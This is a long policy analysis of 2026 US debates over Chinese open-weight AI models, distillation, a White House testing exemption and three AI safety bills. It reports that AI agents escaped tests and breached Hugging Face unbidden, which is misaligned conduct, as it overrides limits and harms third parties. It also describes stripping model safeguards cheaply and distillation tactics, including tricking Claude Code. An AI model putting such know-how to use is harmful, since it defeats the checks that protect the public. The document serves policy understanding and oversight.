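The chairmen began with Anysphere and Airbnb. Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, had reportedly built its Composer 2 model on an open-weight model from Moonshot. Airbnb relied on Alibaba's Qwen for customer service and had publicly called it "fast and cheap". Jones (2026) reported in *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* that the chairmen wanted to know how the companies used Chinese models, why they had chosen them, and what they had discussed with the Chinese developers. They also asked the employees involved to attend a briefing in person.

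The investigation addressed safeguards as part of its concern about distillation. The House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026) quotes the chairmen's letter to Anysphere, which argued that American developers invest heavily in guardrails against help with weapons, hacking and disinformation. The chairmen argued that a company copying these models' abilities may not reproduce the guardrails, and that the copy could then reach hostile states, terrorists and criminals. They described capabilities "stripped out through distillation", meaning that the copier takes a model's abilities without its safeguards. A week earlier, NCITE had shown their colleagues almost the reverse, with models that had lost their safeguards but kept their abilities.

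The investigation combined three concerns that need different remedies:

| Concern | Does an American open-weight model raise it? | Does a Chinese model raise it if outsiders can't get the weights? | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removable safeguards | Yes | No | Safeguards that survive modification, or better defences against the harm itself |
| Chinese origin | No | Yes | Competitive models from elsewhere, and knowing which model a product contains |
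| Distillation | Only if its developer copied another model | Only if its developer copied another model | Detecting and blocking the accounts that do the copying |

The Llama and Gemma models that the Financial Times tested in May were American, and their safeguards still came off within minutes. Outsiders can't remove the safeguards from a Chinese chatbot that runs only on its developer's servers, but its customers have to send their data to a Chinese company. An American business can avoid that by running an open-weight model on its own machines, though the developer may still have trained the model to behave badly. The chairmen cited federal tests in which leading Chinese models repeated Communist Party narratives far more often than comparable American ones.

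Removable safeguards are also easy to confuse with weak ones. In August, the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, called Chinese safeguards "consistently weak" (CNAS 2026). It reported that one DeepSeek model had complied with every request CAISI made for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them. SecureBio found that Kimi K3 refused 26.9% of hazardous biology prompts, while the best closed models refused more than 90%, according to Transformer's *America's sloppiness could boost China's AI race*.

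Better refusal training in China would fix this for people who use the models as released, but it would do little about people prepared to alter them. Suppose an American open-weight model answered 10% of SecureBio's prompts as released, compared with about 73% for K3. If someone stripped the safeguards from both models, each would answer nearly all of the prompts.

### Why American companies used the models

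In April, the chairmen told Airbnb that companies adopting Chinese models were "importing an architecture designed to serve the Chinese state". They also wrote that such models had reportedly grown from about 1% of the world's AI workloads in late 2024 to about 30% by the end of 2025.

By July the chairmen had become more sympathetic to the companies. That month DoorDash's co-founder Andy Fang said that a Moonshot model was "better quality" at a "cheaper cost", Fortune (2026) reported. The start-up Lindy had reportedly replaced Anthropic's tools with DeepSeek's V4 models. The chairmen wrote to DoorDash too, but this time they acknowledged that Chinese open-weight models could perform well, cost less, allow more customisation, and make companies less dependent on a few closed providers. They wanted closer scrutiny of the models, stronger American alternatives, and safeguards tailored to sensitive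 and high-risk uses.

In the July update, the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026), the chairmen also raised the question of whether the United States had an adequate open-weight strategy. They did not want companies and cyber defenders to have to choose between expensive or restricted American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones. Hugging Face had faced roughly that choice when American models declined to help it investigate its own break-in.

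In late July, members of both committees also took part in a war game about what would happen if China obtained hacking abilities like Mythos's. Just over a month later, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3.

### The White House exempts open-weight models

The White House finished its voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models by the August 1 deadline. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that officials would not disclose what was in it, who had seen it, or when companies would start using it. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that the framework was for testing how well advanced American models could hack, and that it came weeks after rogue AI agents had breached companies.

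At a meeting on August 4, officials told leading AI companies that the government would not safety-test open-weight models, according to two people cited in Reuters' *Trump advisers tell AI firms they will not safety-test open-weight models* (2026). The next day, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) described this as an exemption from the voluntary reviews.

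The exemption was probably narrower than it sounded. CAISI had published results for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July and assessed GLM-5.3 in September, so the government kept testing some open-weight models. It seems to have given up reviewing American open-weight models before their release, when testing is most useful because a bad result can still persuade the developer to keep the weights private.

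The exemption also created an odd incentive to publish model weights. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called the framework a "de facto" licensing system, even though it was formally voluntary. If companies treat the reviews as a licensing requirement, a developer could avoid them by publishing its weights. Models that can't be recalled once released would then get less scrutiny than models the developer could still withdraw.

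In mid-August, the week Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, WIRED reported that the White House planned to extend the framework to open-weight models once they matched Mythos Preview at hacking. Such a threshold would exempt most open-weight developers, including small companies and universities, and apply only to the few models that might give attackers new capabilities.

But somebody has to test a model to find out whether it has reached the threshold. If the developer does this, the government has to rely on the developer's methods and candour. If the government does it, it has already begun the testing that the exemption was meant to avoid. Officials would also need to decide whether to test the model as its developer intends to release it or a version trained to be as dangerous as possible. OpenAI's work on gpt-oss showed how much the results can differ.

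The reported threshold concerned only hacking. SecureBio estimated that K3 was about eight months behind the best closed models in biology, and a later model could close that gap without being exceptionally good at hacking. A voluntary American framework also offers no obvious way to influence Z.ai or Moonshot, which made the strongest open-weight models of the summer.

### Arguments over testing before release

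The exemption fits the administration's 2025 AI Action Plan, which left the decision to release a model with its developer. Mark Zuckerberg made a similar case in a 6,500-word manifesto that August, arguing that delaying releases by even a month might end America's lead. He also thought it "inherently problematic" to claim that only an extreme concentration of power could make AI safe. Meta had a direct interest, since it had just released the weights of Muse Glimmer and was preparing to release another model.

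Zuckerberg proposed that companies let the government test intermediate versions of models during training, so that testing would not delay their release. This would help officials prepare, but it could miss abilities that appear late. GLM-5.3's gains in hacking, for example, came late in training and surprised even Z.ai.

Another argument for the exemption concerns marginal risk. If attackers can already download GLM-5.3, delaying an American model of similar ability protects very few people and leaves American businesses with one fewer alternative to Chinese models. This argument was stronger at the end of August than at the start, when an American developer would have been the first to publish such a model and would have added a great deal to what attackers could do.

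The counterargument is that developers do too little of this testing themselves. When neither the developer nor the government tests what an altered model could do, the public finds out after the release. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, checked 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026 against four evaluation practices they had proposed for such models. Only one family met all four, and most met none. Stephen Casper, a co-author, had found similar gaps in an earlier review, so the two findings are not entirely independent.

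Some lawmakers attacked the administration's AI strategy as "ad-hoc", according to Tucker (2026) in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*. The testing framework was still unpublished in September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. This secrecy made the policy hard to judge, because outsiders could not compare the tests with the risks they were supposed to catch. There may be good reasons to keep particular hacking tasks secret, since a developer could train its model to pass them. Those reasons hardly apply to which kinds of model the framework covers, which Conner still counted among the open questions in mid-October.

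The White House also had not answered the chairmen's July question about strategy. On August 20, Stan (2026) noted in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* that open-weight AI was missing from the administration's list of 15 technologies critical to national security, and that OSTP still had to deliver an AI plan.

### The September advisory on distillation

The administration was more forceful about copying. On July 22 OSTP's director said that Moonshot "may have" operated a covert platform to distill American models. In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, made a firmer accusation. In their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), they accused Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens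 from American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

The agencies described how the copying worked. Chinese companies sent requests through resellers that hid who the customer was, and through a grey market of proxies known as "transfer stations". They bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among developers. When an American company blocked one route, their software switched to another. Some requests were designed to extract a model's step-by-step reasoning, which is more useful for training than the answers alone. MiniMax tried to trick Claude Code into believing it was a MiniMax product.

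The agencies concluded that distillation was the core of these companies' strategy. Blocking it should widen the gap between American and Chinese models if Chinese developers depend mainly on copying, but it will achieve less if they now make much of their progress through their own training, as Z.ai's account of GLM-5.3 suggests. Both accounts could be partly right, because a developer can copy a model's general reasoning and then train the result on its own hacking exercises. The agencies listed the models that each company had copied, but the list can't show how much of a finished model's ability came from copying.

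The advisory also contains at least one mistake. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek had collected data from a dozen American models between late 2024 and mid-2025, but the list includes GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September. The error is a reason to be careful with the details, particularly as outsiders can't inspect the account records, but it doesn't refute the broader accusation, which Anthropic and OpenAI had made independently.

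The agencies recommended three immediate steps to American developers: watch for suspicious accounts and patterns of use, subtly alter the answers given to suspected copiers, and share information with other companies. The second step could give innocent customers worse answers without their knowing that the developer had flagged them. None of the three would affect a safety-stripped copy of a model that people can already download. They can't even stop all distillation, because anyone can privately run a model with published weights. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b is one such model, and the agencies listed it among those that Moonshot had copied.

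American developers had also been slow to fix a security flaw that exposed the full reasoning of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. According to Transformer, researchers first reported the flaw in May, and the companies had still not fixed it when a paper on it came out in August. The researchers found signs that Chinese companies had used such reasoning to improve Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, though they called this evidence "suggestive but inconclusive".

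### The report of November 20

Garbarino and Moolenaar published their findings in a report of about 50 pages with a classified annex. The House Select Committee on China announced the report under a headline accusing China of trying to get American companies "addicted" to its models (*Joint Investigation Report*, 2026).

The committees had requested documents and briefings from Airbnb, Anysphere and DoorDash, and had reviewed written answers and records of the companies' internal evaluations. They received classified briefings and sought the views of leading AI developers and cybersecurity executives. Officials, academics and people from the industry took part in private roundtables. They also drew on published research and the September advisory. The House Homeland Security Committee lists five findings, which amount to the following:

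1. American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely, but much of this use is hard to trace.
2. Companies choose the models for their cost, flexibility and near-leading performance, and no American open-weight model competes on both price and quality.
3. Much of China's apparent progress comes from abilities extracted from American models, and American companies are helping to supply the data.
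4. China is deliberately using open weights to make other countries dependent on it, with state money behind the effort, and its companies have begun to charge for what they used to give away.
5. The risks are growing as the models improve, and ordinary evaluations may miss differences in how they behave.

The second finding probably has the strongest evidence, because the committees could ask companies why they had chosen a model and read the evaluations the companies had made at the time. However, evidence from three companies can't show how common the practice is across the economy, and the committees acknowledge in the first finding that nobody can measure it well.

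The chairmen compared Chinese models to telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The comparison is a fair account of how dependence develops, but it is less convincing about what would happen if relations broke down. The chairmen noted that Beijing had reportedly considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models. Downloaded weights cannot be taken back, which makes stripped models hard to deal with but would also let American companies keep using the versions they already had. They would lose access to future versions.

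### What the committees recommended

Smalley (2026) counted 12 recommendations and described the main ones in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*. The committees arranged the recommendations in five groups.

"Build the American Alternative" responds to the complaint that companies lack alternatives to Chinese models. The committees want an American open-weight AI initiative. If it produced good, inexpensive models, companies like Airbnb would have less reason to use Qwen, and no ban would be necessary. It would also put more capable open-weight models into circulation, and people can remove the safeguards from American models too. Funding tamper-resistance research or worst-case tests before release would make such an initiative much safer.

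Under "Know What Is Running", the committees address models that companies adapt, rename and build into other products. The measures Smalley described include a standard for where models come from and an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models and other components in a product. Cursor's customers could have learned from such a list that Composer 2 began as a Moonshot model, if Anysphere had filled it in honestly. Buyers would struggle to spot a false entry because current methods trace a model's ancestry poorly. The list also would not help identify safety-stripped copies that criminals run at home, because they will not publish one.

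The longest group, "Share Threat Information and Strengthen Defenses", is also the most relevant to safety-stripped models. Quicker warnings and better-protected networks help against attackers whether or not the models they use have intact safeguards. These measures might have helped the South Korean banks.

"Impose Costs on Illicit Extraction" targets distillation. Penalties might deter companies that want to sell to American customers or buy American technology. They would be less of a threat to a company under sanctions, such as Z.ai, which was already on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts what listed foreign companies can buy from the United States. The listing did not stop Z.ai from training GLM-5.3, and it does not stop Americans from downloading the model.

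The last group, "Set Durable Rules and Work with Allies", reflects how easily weights, like any other file, cross borders. The committees also want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. The headline of the committee's press release, listed by the Targeted News Service, includes this demand. Such a ban could protect a power company from a model with hidden faults, but it would not stop an attacker from using the same model against the company.

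Of the main recommendations Smalley described, only the systematic evaluation of Chinese models bears directly on removable safeguards. Even that would require evaluators to test altered copies, which CAISI did not do with GLM-5.2. Evaluating only Chinese models would also leave out stripped copies of American models, and members of Congress may have used some of these at NCITE's session.

Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, thought the report was most valuable for explaining the risk of the United States not competing seriously in cheap open models. He told Smalley that companies and utilities would "as always" neglect security to save money. His criticism suggests that a better American model would also have to be cheap.

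### How much the report depends on Anthropic

The most alarming claims about misuse in the chairmen's foreword concern GLM-5.3. They wrote that an American frontier developer had found the model comparable to Mythos Preview at building complete exploits on its own. The developer was Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and made Mythos Preview, but the chairmen did not name it or mention the conflict of interest. They also wrote that people could strip the model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars of computing, which matches Anthropic's estimate of about $4,400.

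Independent tests support these claims unevenly:

| Claim in the foreword | Main evidence | Support from others |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 is the most capable open-weight model at hacking | CAISI's assessment | Strong. Irregular also got its best open-weight result from the model. |
| It builds complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview | Anthropic's test | Moderate. CAISI put it about four months behind the best American models, and Mythos Preview was about four months older. |
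| Stripping its safeguards costs a few thousand dollars | Anthropic's test | Indirect. Other researchers have cheaply stripped many smaller models. |
| Chinese models are no longer a safe six months behind at hacking | Several tests | Good for short tasks, weaker for long attacks, where Irregular's results suggest a gap of about eight months. |

The chairmen could have made most of their case without Anthropic, by citing the July results from CAISI and AISI. The committees had good reason to trust the direction of Anthropic's result in the comparison with Mythos Preview, but the test was too small to show how close the two models were. The safeguards claim would have been much easier to rely on if the government had tested a stripped copy of GLM-5.3 and recorded the cost and the loss of ability.

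### Where the policy stood in December

The executive branch began restricting Chinese models before the committees reported. On October 19 the Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to keep DeepSeek's technology out of their computer systems, according to the House Select Committee on China's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). The order covers only DeepSeek, and agencies may struggle to find DeepSeek models that suppliers have renamed or built into other software.

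Officials had also considered stricter measures. In 2025 the Commerce Department looked at adding several Chinese AI laboratories to the Entity List, and officials drafted an executive order that would have made American companies liable for security breaches involving Chinese models they hosted. Tom's Hardware reported that the administration paused these plans over concerns about their market impact, then revived them after new Chinese open-weight models were released. It also described an outright ban as nearly impossible to enforce when anyone can download the weights. The liability proposal is easier to enforce because it applies to identifiable American companies, but it also would not stop people from running a model privately.

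On December 2, by contrast, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). The group argued that companies in every sector benefit from these models, partly through lower costs. Its members have a commercial interest in cheap models, but the committees' second finding supports the point about cost.

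At the start of December, federal policy was strictest about the use of DeepSeek in government offices and about companies that copied American models. Testing remained voluntary. Without a published framework, outsiders could not tell whether the August exemption for open-weight models was still in force, or whether an American company would have to show anyone a model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview before releasing it.

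## September to December 2026: the bills in Congress and what shaped them

In the first week of December 2026, members of Congress published two bills that would require testing of advanced AI models. Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act on December 2, according to Targeted News Service. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act a day later. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had outlined a revised version of the FRONTIER Act in November.

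*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), published in the newsletter Transformer, compares the three bills. Each bill would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. The comparison does not mention open weights, although the power to block a release matters most for a model that nobody can withdraw afterward. The table also includes a draft that Senate negotiators were working on in September.

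| Bill | Who would test models | Power over releases | Stronger state laws | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | The Commerce Secretary could block a release or order an emergency halt | Stay in force | Discussion draft, December 2 |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Developers would need approval before release | Stay in force | Introduced December 3 |
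| Revised FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | The government could block dangerous models, but would set no binding safety standards | Stay in force | Outlined November 19 |
| Senate negotiators' draft | – | The government could block unsafe models | Overridden | Under negotiation in September |

### How the bills developed

The FRONTIER Act began as part of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft circulated in June. On July 23, Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the draft's core provisions on advanced models as a separate bill, with four more cosponsors from both parties. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post, described the seven weeks between the draft and the bill as fast for Congress on any subject.

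The July version set duties that varied with the developer's size, including independent audits, incident reports, risk management plans, and model cards (short public descriptions of a model and its testing). It would also have set uniform national standards to avoid differing state laws, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

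The plan to override state laws was controversial. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the June draft the best federal framework yet proposed for the safety of advanced AI, but thought it would do more harm than good because it would override so many state laws. In November Trahan replaced the national standard with a federal minimum that states could exceed. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) reported in *Policy can still work on short timelines* that the new version also covers the risk of recursive self-improvement, in which an AI trains a more powerful successor by itself. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill, though Trahan says they are still talking.

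Separately, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 10 that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill the following week. Four days later, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws.

A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid harming others. It could greatly affect open-weight developers, because courts usually ask what harm a company could have foreseen, and every developer now knows that people remove models' refusals. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have imposed a similar duty.

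The senators missed their September target. A reported bill from the Republican leader John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar appears to be the same effort. It was still far from a deal by October 9, according to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026).

Other senators had simpler ideas. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that Kennedy planned a "kill switch" bill, Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence, and Josh Hawley had his own safety bill, but senators said none of these was moving. Bullis (2026) reported in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* that by mid-September members of both chambers had introduced dozens of bills to regulate the AI industry or help it grow. Members also had a September bill to promote American open-source models.

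### How each bill would stop a release

Under the SAFE AI Act, the government would write safety standards and place evaluators inside AI companies. The evaluators would test each model before the company used it internally or offered it to anyone else. If a model seemed unacceptably dangerous, the Commerce Secretary could block its release. The bill also provides for civil penalties, and it allows emergency orders, which Rep. Sara Jacobs says are for cases of serious and immediate danger (the sponsors make their case in Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)).

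SAFE is the only one of the three that directly addresses the pace of AI development. The bill would let CAISI, which now tests models under voluntary agreements, require a company to set and follow limits on how quickly its models' abilities grow. CAISI could also require "meaningful human oversight" of the work. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

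The MONITOR Act would create a licensing system under which developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent organisations would evaluate the models. Hashim and colleagues see this as writing the Trump administration's current practice into law, which fits Conner's description of the White House framework as "de facto" licensing.

Licensing and a veto can produce different results even if officials apply the same standard. If the office is short of staff, licensing keeps models private while applications wait, whereas under a veto developers may release models that nobody has examined closely. A mistaken release is easier to correct for a closed model than for an open-weight one, so licensing offers more protection when the weights are open, but it also means longer delays for developers whose models turn out to be harmless.

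The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three, relying on independent audits rather than binding federal safety standards. It would probably be the easiest for an open-weight developer to comply with, since a company can pay for an audit and publish a risk plan whether or not it keeps control of its model. But without binding standards, it is less clear when the government would use its power to block a model.

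### Publication, altered copies and foreign developers

The bills' effect on open-weight models depends first on whether publishing the weights counts as deploying the model. It does under California's SB 53. Under a narrower definition, a company could argue that it had only published a file and that whoever ran the model had deployed it. A federal law with that gap would give companies the same odd incentive to publish weights as the White House's August exemption.

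The evaluators would also need to test altered copies of a model, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. The SAFE AI Act lets the government set the standards, and the government could require such tests, but none of the provisions Hashim and colleagues describe requires them.

Responsibility for altered copies is harder to settle. The *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Rep. Trahan's office lists "material modification" among the defined terms, so FRONTIER's predecessor took some account of models that change after their first release. Such a definition can make a company retest its own model after a major update, or make an outsider who changes the model responsible for the result.

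If "material" refers to computing power or cost, as in SB 1047 and the EU's guidelines, the definition won't cover someone who strips a model's refusals for $200. If it refers to the effect on safety, it will cover that person, but perhaps also a business that weakens the refusals by accident. A definition based on intent would separate these cases better, though regulators would first have to find the person responsible. Under any of these definitions, the July version of FRONTIER probably would not have covered most people who alter models, because it focused on the largest developers.

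Foreign developers present a more basic problem. Z.ai, which made the most capable open-weight hacking model of 2026, is a Chinese company on the Commerce Department's Entity List and is very unlikely to accept American officials as resident evaluators. The Commerce Secretary could refuse to approve its next model, but Z.ai could publish the weights anyway from a server in China. An American law can control what companies in the United States do, including hosting sites that offer a Chinese model for download and cloud companies that rent out machines to run it. Those companies could remove a prohibited model, but people could still download it from abroad.

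All three bills would therefore restrict American open-weight developers more than their Chinese competitors unless the bills also put duties on American hosts. Supporters of open release see this as a serious drawback. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) argues that Chinese laboratories have become the default source of open-weight models worldwide. It proposes a legal safe harbor for American laboratories, which would protect them from liability if they met certain conditions.

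### Would the SAFE AI Act end open-weight publishing?

One objection to the SAFE AI Act is that its approval and liability rules would together make it impossible to publish the weights of an advanced model. As with SB 1047, the argument about approval is that no open-weight model with strong dangerous abilities can pass if the standards require a model to stay safe after people modify it.

For the most dangerous models, this is largely right. An example with invented figures shows why a regulator might approve a closed model but refuse an otherwise identical open-weight one. Suppose officials see a 5% chance that their tests missed an ability that would cause $1 billion of damage a month.

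expected damage = chance of a missed danger × damage per month × months in use

The developer of a closed model could withdraw it after one month, so the expected damage is $50 million. Copies of the open-weight model might stay in use for two years, which raises the figure to $1.2 billion. If another developer would have published an equally capable model six months later, the release adds $300 million, six times the figure for the closed model.

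The objection is overstated if it refers to all open-weight publishing. A model without strong dangerous abilities could meet the standards even after someone removed its refusals, as OpenAI argued for gpt-oss and Thinking Machines for Inkling. The SAFE AI Act is also about frontier models, the most advanced ones, and most open-weight models are well behind them. The number of open-weight models it would affect depends on where the drafters set the threshold and whether they raise it as ordinary models improve. If the threshold stayed fixed, the law would cover more open-weight models each year.

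The liability rule is harder to assess. According to Hashim and colleagues, developers would be liable for "unintended actions their models take against third-parties". The July breach of Hugging Face clearly fits that description, because nobody had told OpenAI's agents to carry it out.

Deliberate misuse of a stripped model fits less well. If a criminal orders a stripped model to attack a bank and it does, the model has done what its user intended but not what its developer intended. Open-weight developers would escape liability for most of the misuse described in congressional briefings if the user's intention is what counts. Using the developer's intention instead would make them liable for nearly all of it, and few companies would publish a capable model on those terms.

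Even the narrower reading could be expensive for developers. If a hospital downloaded an open-weight model to manage its records, and the model broke into a supplier's system to get a file, the developer might have to pay because the hospital did not intend the break-in. Yet the developer could not have monitored or corrected the model. The parties would also argue over the cause, because the hospital might have fine-tuned the model or given it careless instructions.

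The developer of a closed model can spread such costs across its paying customers, but an open-weight developer often earns nothing from people who download its model. If one download in a million led to a $10 million judgment, a model with 3 million downloads a month, about as many as gpt-oss-120b, would cost its developer $30 million a month. That rate is invented and may be far too high, but even a low rate would worry a university or a small company. Congress could reduce the problem by capping damages or by moving liability to whoever modified or used the model.

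The sponsors did not discuss open weights when they announced the outline in November. Maloy said the bill would give companies clear rules and bring in outsiders to check their work. Beyer said the three were still seeking comments from experts and safety leaders, so they may change the parts that worry open-weight developers. If Congress passed both this bill and the September bill to promote American open-source models, the government could encourage a company to build an advanced open-weight model and then forbid the company to publish it.

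### When the rules could take effect

Any of these bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse. Sponsors would then have to reintroduce them in the new Congress, which Democrats will control. Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act with a month left, so he was probably setting out a position for 2027.

Under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most other measures would begin only after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the bill's biggest problem.

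The delay looks even longer when compared with the capability gap between open and closed models. If the SAFE AI Act became law on March 1, 2027, most of its rules would begin on September 1, 2028. If the gap stayed at four to eight months, people could by then download models equal to the best closed ones of January to May 2028. Those closed models would have come out without the compulsory tests, 10 to 14 months after the Act became law.

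During those 18 months the government would depend on emergency orders, which could stop an open-weight release only if they were issued before publication. Without compulsory testing, officials might not know about a dangerous model in time.

States could act sooner. On November 18 California published a report that Newsom had commissioned. It recommended giving the state power to order emergency shutdowns and to cap recursive self-improvement. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra said that, starting in January, he would work with the legislature on the recommendations. Because none of the three bills overrides stronger state laws, an open-weight developer could satisfy a new federal regulator and still face stricter rules in California.

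### Evidence that briefings shaped the bills

The best evidence that a briefing influenced a bill would be a sponsor or committee naming the briefing as a reason for it. A provision that matches a briefer's recommendation is weaker evidence, because other people may have recommended the same thing. Timing is weaker still, because every bill from the second half of 2026 came after the April briefings, whether or not they influenced it.

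The table shows the results of this test for the briefings and the main rival explanations. The sponsors column draws on Schiff's September essay and the SAFE sponsors' November statements.

| Possible influence | Did a sponsor name it? | Does a provision match? | Does the timing fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCITE's demonstrations of stripped models | No | None in Transformer's comparison | Yes |
| Company briefings and testimony | Schiff, in general terms | Partly: a larger role for CAISI | Yes |
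| The breach of Hugging Face | Jacobs, without naming the companies | Yes: emergency orders, and liability for unintended actions | For the autumn bills, but not the June draft |
| The announcement of Mythos Preview | No | Partly: testing before release | Yes |
| The midterm elections | No | Partly: stronger state laws stay in force | For the November and December versions |

Some members left NCITE's April session with a new sense of urgency. Andy Ogles, August Pfluger, Andrew Garbarino and Gabe Evans all took part, but none of them is among the SAFE AI Act's three sponsors or FRONTIER's original sponsors. This does not rule out a connection between the session and the bills, because members can influence a bill without sponsoring it.

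Garbarino is the most plausible link between the session and the bill. He chaired the committee that took part in the session, and he held talks with Obernolte, who was leading the work on FRONTIER in the House. He could have passed on what he had seen, but the talks are not evidence that anything in the bill came from the session. The June draft ran to 269 pages and came out about six weeks after the session, which suggests that its drafters had begun much earlier and that much of the bill did not come from the session.

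The content of the bills is stronger evidence that NCITE had little influence on them. NCITE's distinctive message was that anyone can download a model without refusals and run it privately. A bill based mainly on that message would deal with altered copies, the sites that host them, or the testing of models with their safeguards removed. The provisions in Transformer's comparison cover government evaluators, licences, agents that act on their own and the speed of AI development, and drafting them required no knowledge of abliteration.

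Within about two weeks of NCITE's second event, on September 1, the Senate draft had leaked, Kennedy had announced his bill and Beyer was leading a bipartisan push for regulation. This timing doesn't show that the event influenced Congress, because it would look the same if nobody from Congress had attended. Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Wait for Disaster to Strike'* (2026) connected Beyer's push with cyberattacks and national security, concerns that were in the news every week by then.

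There is somewhat better evidence that the companies' briefings shaped the bills. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) wrote that he had spent four years learning about AI from experts, companies and researchers. This is direct evidence that such contacts shaped a sponsor's views, though he named no particular briefing. He also praised a suggestion to place independent monitors inside AI companies, and three months later he introduced a bill that relies on independent evaluators. But the June draft had already defined "independent verification organization", so the idea of outside evaluators was circulating well before his essay.

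Logan Graham's testimony for Anthropic in December 2025 also matches part of the bills. He asked Congress to make CAISI's testing permanent, and the June draft had a section on CAISI in its opening title. The SAFE AI Act would give the centre far more power than he requested. The idea may not have come from him, since CAISI was already the government's AI testing body and so the natural starting point for any testing law.

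The official document most clearly linked to briefings is the House report on Chinese models, not any of the bills. The committees published the report on November 20, a day after the outlines of the SAFE AI Act and the revised FRONTIER Act came out, so it cannot have shaped either outline. As Transformer describes them, the three bills do not single out Chinese models.

### The rival causes

Of the possible influences on the bills, the breach of Hugging Face has the strongest evidence. When Rep. Sara Jacobs's office announced the outline, she complained that AI developers were still regulating themselves even though their models had escaped from tests and attacked other businesses. Beyer mentioned "recent AI incidents", and Schiff had written in September about developers losing control of "rogue collusive AI agents". The SAFE AI Act also fits the breach, since its rule on unintended actions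 against third parties addresses rogue agents much better than it addresses criminals with stripped models.

The breach led to legislation almost immediately. On July 23, Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, reported on a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models, and linked it to the incident. By October, Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, also supported a kill switch for models that "go rogue".

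Obernolte and Trahan introduced the original FRONTIER Act on the same day as that report, but its main provisions, including audits and incident reports, came from the June draft, which predated the breach. The breach may have encouraged them to introduce the bill sooner.

Mythos Preview is a better explanation for the June draft. Bullock saw a remarkable change in the policy debate after Anthropic announced the model in April, especially among Trump administration officials who had spent months dismissing the national security risks of AI. He was well placed to notice such a change, though he was not a sponsor explaining his own bill.

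The effect of Mythos itself is hard to separate from the effect of the briefings about it. Anthropic briefed committee staff on April 23 and demonstrated the model to members on May 13, about three weeks before the June draft appeared. The public record does not show whether members who changed their minds that spring did so because of the news, a briefing, or a change of mind among administration officials. If the briefings mattered, it was probably because they made a threat from closed models more vivid, and the bills' focus on testing before release is consistent with that.

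In October Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than FRONTIER and argued that it might make dangerous releases legally harder to stop. The draft shows that the company tried to influence legislation directly; there is no such evidence for most briefings. But the bills that followed were stronger than Anthropic's draft, and SAFE was much stronger than FRONTIER. Even if the sponsors used the company's evidence, they did not adopt its preferred law. Lobbyists may still succeed by weakening the bills or delaying a vote, and the 18-month wait in the SAFE AI Act would suit most developers, whoever proposed it.

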